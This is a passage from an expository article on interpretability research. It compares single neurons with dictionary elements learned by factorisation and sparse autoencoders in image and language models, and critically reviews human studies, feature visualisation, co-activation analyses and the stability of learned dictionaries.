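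The result for Q depends on asking for only one element. With two, the factorisation could also return neurons A and B as separate elements and use both for every active patch. A preference for sparse codes, in which few elements are active, favours the combined element. If elements have length 1, the coefficients for the vector (4, 4) total 5.66 when the code uses (1, 1)/√2, but 8 when it uses A and B separately.

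Sparse autoencoders build this preference into their training. An autoencoder is a small network that encodes a vector and then reconstructs it from the code. For an activation vector x, a common version calculates

z = ReLU(Wx) and x̂ = Dz,

and adjusts W and D to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …). A larger λ favours codes with fewer active elements. Another version, TopK, simply keeps the k largest values in each code and sets the rest to zero.

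Once trained, a sparse autoencoder encodes a new vector with one matrix multiplication, whereas the factorisation has to search for the best code. But the autoencoder's elements can have negative weights. Colin and colleagues see this as a drawback for activations recorded after a ReLU, because an element can then point to a part of activation space that the layer's activations never reach. They chose the factorisation for this reason and because its results depend less on the settings.

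### Matching an element to each neuron

Colin and colleagues studied ResNet50 and VGG16, two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They selected 80 neurons from 43 layers of ResNet50, based on the neurons in Zimmermann and colleagues' 2023 study, and 80 random neurons from 11 layers of VGG16.

For each neuron, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most and recorded the activations of its whole layer. They factorised these activations with CRAFT, an existing method for finding concepts in image networks, and got ten dictionary elements. They chose the element that was strongest in the largest number of the 300 images. A random choice might have picked an element that captured only noise. Choosing the element most important to the network's output would have favoured the dictionary, since the neurons weren't selected by importance.

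They also used activation times gradient to check that the elements matter to the network. The elements influenced the output about as much as the neurons did in ResNet50, and slightly more in VGG16.

Participants did a task from Borowski and colleagues in which they chose between two photographs, with nine strongly activating and nine contrasting real images for reference. Each participant did the task for either neurons or elements, not both. For each neuron, the researchers drew the nine strongly activating images at random from its top 150, so participants saw more than the most extreme cases.

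### The monkey problem

The first experiment revealed a flaw in the task. In one trial, the contrasting images showed monkeys, so a participant could choose correctly by ruling out the monkey, without knowing what activated the neuron. The same problem can arise with other neurons. For example, a neuron that detects fish scales responds most to photographs of fish and may respond least to photographs of dogs, so participants can sort the images by animal and ignore the scales.

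In the second experiment, the researchers therefore looked for contrasting images of the same kinds of object. Among the 400 images that least activated the neuron or element, they looked for ones with the same labels as the strongly activating images. If they found too few, they matched on broader categories, such as dogs in general instead of one breed, using WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. This failed for one of the 80 neurons, which they left out. They applied the same control to VGG16 in the third experiment.

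| Experiment | Network | Labels matched | Accuracy for neurons | Accuracy for elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | No | 78.8±1.5% | 83.5±1.4% |
| II | ResNet50 | Yes | 76.2±1.6% | 85.1±1.4% |
| III | VGG16 | Yes | 77.1±1.6% | 81.5±1.5% |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals, and the difference between neurons and elements is significant in all three experiments. Participants in the second experiment knew the answer in 52% of trials with ResNet50's neurons and 70% with its elements, after the same correction for guessing as in Borowski's experiments.

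The results come from the 392 people who passed the attention checks and met the other requirements. The reported total of 16,835 responses apparently includes responses from those who did not, since it equals 35 for each of the 481 people recruited.

Earlier human evidence for dictionaries was much more limited. In the language-model study that Colin and colleagues cite, a single author rated all 162 neurons and elements. The new experiments are a clear improvement, but they compare a whole neuron with only part of what it does. If a neuron responds to cats and cars, and the selected element captures only cats, the element's images will be more consistent. The other nine elements might be much harder to understand, and participants never saw them. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that dictionaries for a layer's full activations still need testing. After looking through the trials, they also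 think that matching the labels only partly solved the monkey problem.

### Deeper layers

Accuracy for dictionary elements rose with depth in both networks, with a correlation of 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For single neurons, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. Colin and colleagues conclude that dictionaries help more in deeper layers.

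That is plausible for ResNet50, but the two correlations in VGG16 are fairly close. A significant correlation for elements and a non-significant one for neurons aren't enough alone to show that the gap between elements and neurons grows. The whole-image format may also have made early elements look worse than they are, because an early element might respond to a small edge that is hard to find in a photograph.

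### How the choice of unit changes the ranking

The two networks are about equally interpretable when judged by their neurons, at 76.2% for ResNet50 and 77.1% for VGG16. ResNet50 is more interpretable when judged by dictionary elements, at 85.1% against 81.5%. A 2024 automated version of the task had put VGG16 slightly ahead, but it used only neurons.

Colin and colleagues suggest that ResNet50 has more superposition, which hides its interpretable features from anyone who looks at single neurons. To test this, they measured how close each element is to a single neuron. For an element d in a layer of p neurons, the axis-alignment score is

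(√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1),

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖d‖₂ is the length of the vector. With four neurons, √p is 2 and the denominator is 1.

| Element | ‖d‖₁ | ‖d‖₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.59 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The average score was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. In a layer of 512 neurons, an element that weighted about 195 neurons equally and ignored the rest would score 0.40, and one that used about 166 would score 0.45. Random directions score about 0.20. The elements in both networks are therefore closer to single neurons than random directions are, but still combine many neurons.

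The difference between the networks is statistically significant, but a low score doesn't prove superposition. In Q, two neurons always fire together, and the element (1, 1) gets the lowest possible score for a layer of two neurons. Yet this layer has fewer features than neurons, which is the opposite of superposition. ResNet50's lower score could also come from neurons that duplicate each other. In the abstract of the journal version, Colin and colleagues say only that the lower score is consistent with "potentially more superposed representations".

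### Showing patches instead of whole images

A dictionary element is a list of weights, so people still need pictures to interpret it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that whole top images are often uninformative for elements in early layers, which may respond to a single patch. A 16×16 patch covers about half a per cent of a 224×224 image. The researchers therefore showed the patches that activated each element most, along with the images they came from.

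This made early elements much clearer. For example, one element in the first layer of a vision transformer detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fits within a single patch. Someone who saw only the whole photographs would probably notice the objects and miss the corners.

The researchers trained TopK autoencoders on every layer of three vision transformers and annotated about 6,600 elements by hand. They also mixed pictures of elements and neurons, without showing which was which, and asked whether each was interpretable. Both the researchers and sixteen people without experience in the field rated the elements higher than the neurons in every layer. Interpretability was generally higher in the early and late layers than in the middle. This supports the suspicion that using whole images made early elements seem less interpretable in Colin and colleagues' study, though the networks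 and dictionaries differ.

But a yes-or-no rating doesn't test whether the interpretation is right, and patches can mislead too. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) learned a dictionary of 32,000 elements for the vision transformer DINOv2. Some of the most important elements for recognising a class respond everywhere in the photograph except on the object. One element responds to the area around a rabbit and stops responding if the rabbit is removed. Its top patches might show only grass, so a viewer would reasonably conclude that it detects grass.

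### An optimised image for a learned feature

A researcher can also optimise images for dictionary elements, which are combinations of neurons learned from real activations rather than chosen by hand.

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, did this for ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, after training it further on ten classes of photographs. He averaged the 512 neurons of its last convolutional layer over all positions and trained a sparse autoencoder on the resulting vectors. For an element with activation φ(x), he then searched for the image x that maximises

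φ(x) − λ₁‖x‖² − λ₂TV(x).

The second term penalises large pixel values, and the third penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. Flovik also randomly altered the image at every step, as in *Feature Visualization*. For an element active mainly on photographs of golf balls, the optimiser started from noise, produced round shapes and ended with objects with a golf ball's texture.

Because this autoencoder has no ReLU, φ(x) is a weighted sum of averaged neuron values. Like other such sums, it can be high even if some of the neurons involved don't fire, or if they fire in different places. An element's activation can also be negative, and an image that maximises φ(x) doesn't show what makes it strongly negative.

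Flovik used real images for another element, which responds to towers. Its top examples include churches and old petrol pumps shaped like columns. To find out whether the network uses it, he changed the weights between the last layer and the class scores. To suppress an element, he replaced each weight wᵢⱼ from neuron j to class i with

wᵢⱼ · max(0, 1 − α|cⱼ|),

where cⱼ is neuron j's weight in the element and α sets the strength. With α = 1, a neuron with a weight of 0.8 in the element keeps only 20% of its influence on the class scores, while one with a weight of 0.1 keeps 90%.

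Suppressing the tower element reduced the network's accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected its accuracy on churches. Flovik suggests that the network can also recognise churches by other features, such as stained glass. The top images show that both classes activate the element, but they can't show that the network depends on it for only one of them.

However, the intervention weakens every neuron that the element uses, and with them any other elements that share those neurons. Suppressing the tower element also slightly improved accuracy on chainsaws. Flovik takes this to mean that the network had learned to treat towers as evidence against a chainsaw, but the shared neurons could also explain it.

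### Elements that fire together

With a learned dictionary, each activation vector is still a combination, but of dictionary elements instead of neurons. The matrix ZᵀZ, used in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), is one way to study which elements occur together. It is the equivalent, for elements, of the Gram matrix that the diversity term is based on.

In the dictionary for DINOv2, about 8 of the 32,000 elements are active on each patch, which gives 28 active pairs out of about 512 million possible ones. Fel and colleagues found that elements fire together more systematically than chance would predict, but without forming clear clusters. They also compared the elements' co-activation with the similarity between their directions and found a correlation of only 0.28, so similar directions are a poor guide to which elements fire together.

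Raw counts of how often elements fire together can also mislead. Three of the elements are active across the whole dataset and indicate whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. They often fire with other elements just because they fire so often.

*MetaSAEs* (2026) instead treats each element as on or off and calculates a correlation, φ. This requires a fixed definition of "on". A popular type of autoencoder limits how many elements are on across a whole batch of inputs, so whether an element is on for one word can depend on the other words in the batch. The researchers therefore used five million tokens to set a separate threshold for each element. They also found that a penalty during training can weaken these correlations.

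Neurons or features can act together even when the dictionary elements are only weakly correlated. Suppose a third set of patches contains equal numbers of (4, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 4). A dictionary with only the elements (1, 0) and (0, 1) has to use both for (4, 4), so ZᵀZ shows that they fire together. A sparse dictionary with room for a third element can add (1, 1)/√2 and use it alone for (4, 4). Then no two elements are ever active together, although the two neurons still are. If (1, 0) stood for a dog and (0, 1) for a ball, the new element would look like a separate feature, "dog with ball".

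Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, looked for such merging in artificial data with known features. When there are only two features and one occurs only with the other, the best possible solution is known to merge them. But none of the 200 trained autoencoders merged features, and none recovered the full set of true features. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but the learned element closest to a true feature typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with it. Their codes had about ten times as many active elements as the true codes. The 200 runs cover only 10 of 165 planned combinations of settings, so other settings may give better results.

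*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) likewise finds that its own training method can recover all the features only when their co-occurrence is below a critical level. Features that often act together are the most relevant to the study of combinations, but they may also be the hardest for a dictionary to separate.

### One concept spread over several elements

Sometimes elements belong together even though they seldom fire together. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that the language model Llama 3.1 8B represents days of the week, temperatures and colours along curves or surfaces instead of single directions. The days, for instance, lie roughly on a circle.

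Four dictionary elements that point north, east, south and west can be combined in non-negative amounts to represent every point on a circle. A point 30 degrees north of east is 0.87 of east plus 0.5 of north. The elements for north and south never fire together, but both belong to the same circle. With more elements, each can cover just a small arc. If the circle represents the days of the week, a researcher who inspects one element may find a detector for "Wednesday" and not notice that it is part of a circle.

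Bhalla and colleagues found that real dictionaries often mix these arrangements, so many redundant elements cover the same curve. To find the groups, they fitted an Ising model, a statistical model from physics. It gives each pair of elements a positive coupling if they tend to fire together and a negative one if they tend not to. The method recovered the correct groups in artificial data and found both known and new groups in the language model, but the researchers warn that elements with mixed meanings make it unreliable.

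A similar problem occurs across space in images. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) examined autoencoders trained on DINOv2, where a concept often extends over many neighbouring patches. The standard autoencoders captured too little of what stays the same between neighbours and too much of what changes quickly. One concept can therefore be split between elements that respond to adjacent patches. Counting which elements fire on the same patch would not show that these elements belong to the same concept.

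### What the dictionary leaves out

The dictionary elements usually don't add up exactly to the original activation vector. The researchers who studied three vision transformers accepted autoencoders whose squared error was below 15% of the vector's squared length. At that limit, the error for a vector of length 10 has length 3.9. No dictionary element describes this remainder, but later layers can still use it.

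In the same study, the researchers selected the units that contribute most to a class score and measured how much of the score those units could reproduce. In a transformer trained to classify images, the average over different numbers of units was 94.1% for elements and 61.4% for neurons. The advantage was even larger in the other two networks. This is good evidence that elements describe the computation more compactly than neurons do. But the selected units could include the reconstruction error, and in an example for Granny Smith apples, the error seemed to contribute substantially to the elements in some layers.

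A different training run can also produce a different dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared autoencoders for one layer of a small language model, Pythia-160M, that differed only in their random starting weights. Even across nine autoencoders, about 35% of the elements appeared in only one. The elements that all the autoencoders shared tended to be those that fired most often, and larger dictionaries overlapped less.

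Bhalla and colleagues offer a partly reassuring explanation. Two dictionaries can have different elements and still represent the same circle, just as north, east, south and west cover a circle as well as northeast, southeast, southwest and northwest do. In that case the elements are meaningful as a group, but there is no particular reason to treat any one of them as the network's own feature. Flovik also found that the elements could vary between training runs, while suppressing a class's main element had consistent effects.

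Fel and colleagues made their dictionary more stable by requiring each element to be a weighted average of typical activation vectors from ImageNet photographs. This keeps the elements close to combinations that really occur, but makes the dictionary depend on those photographs. Colin and colleagues' dictionaries depend on far fewer images, since each comes from the 300 that most activate one neuron. An element that looks clear on those images could change if the researchers included images that activate the neuron only moderately.
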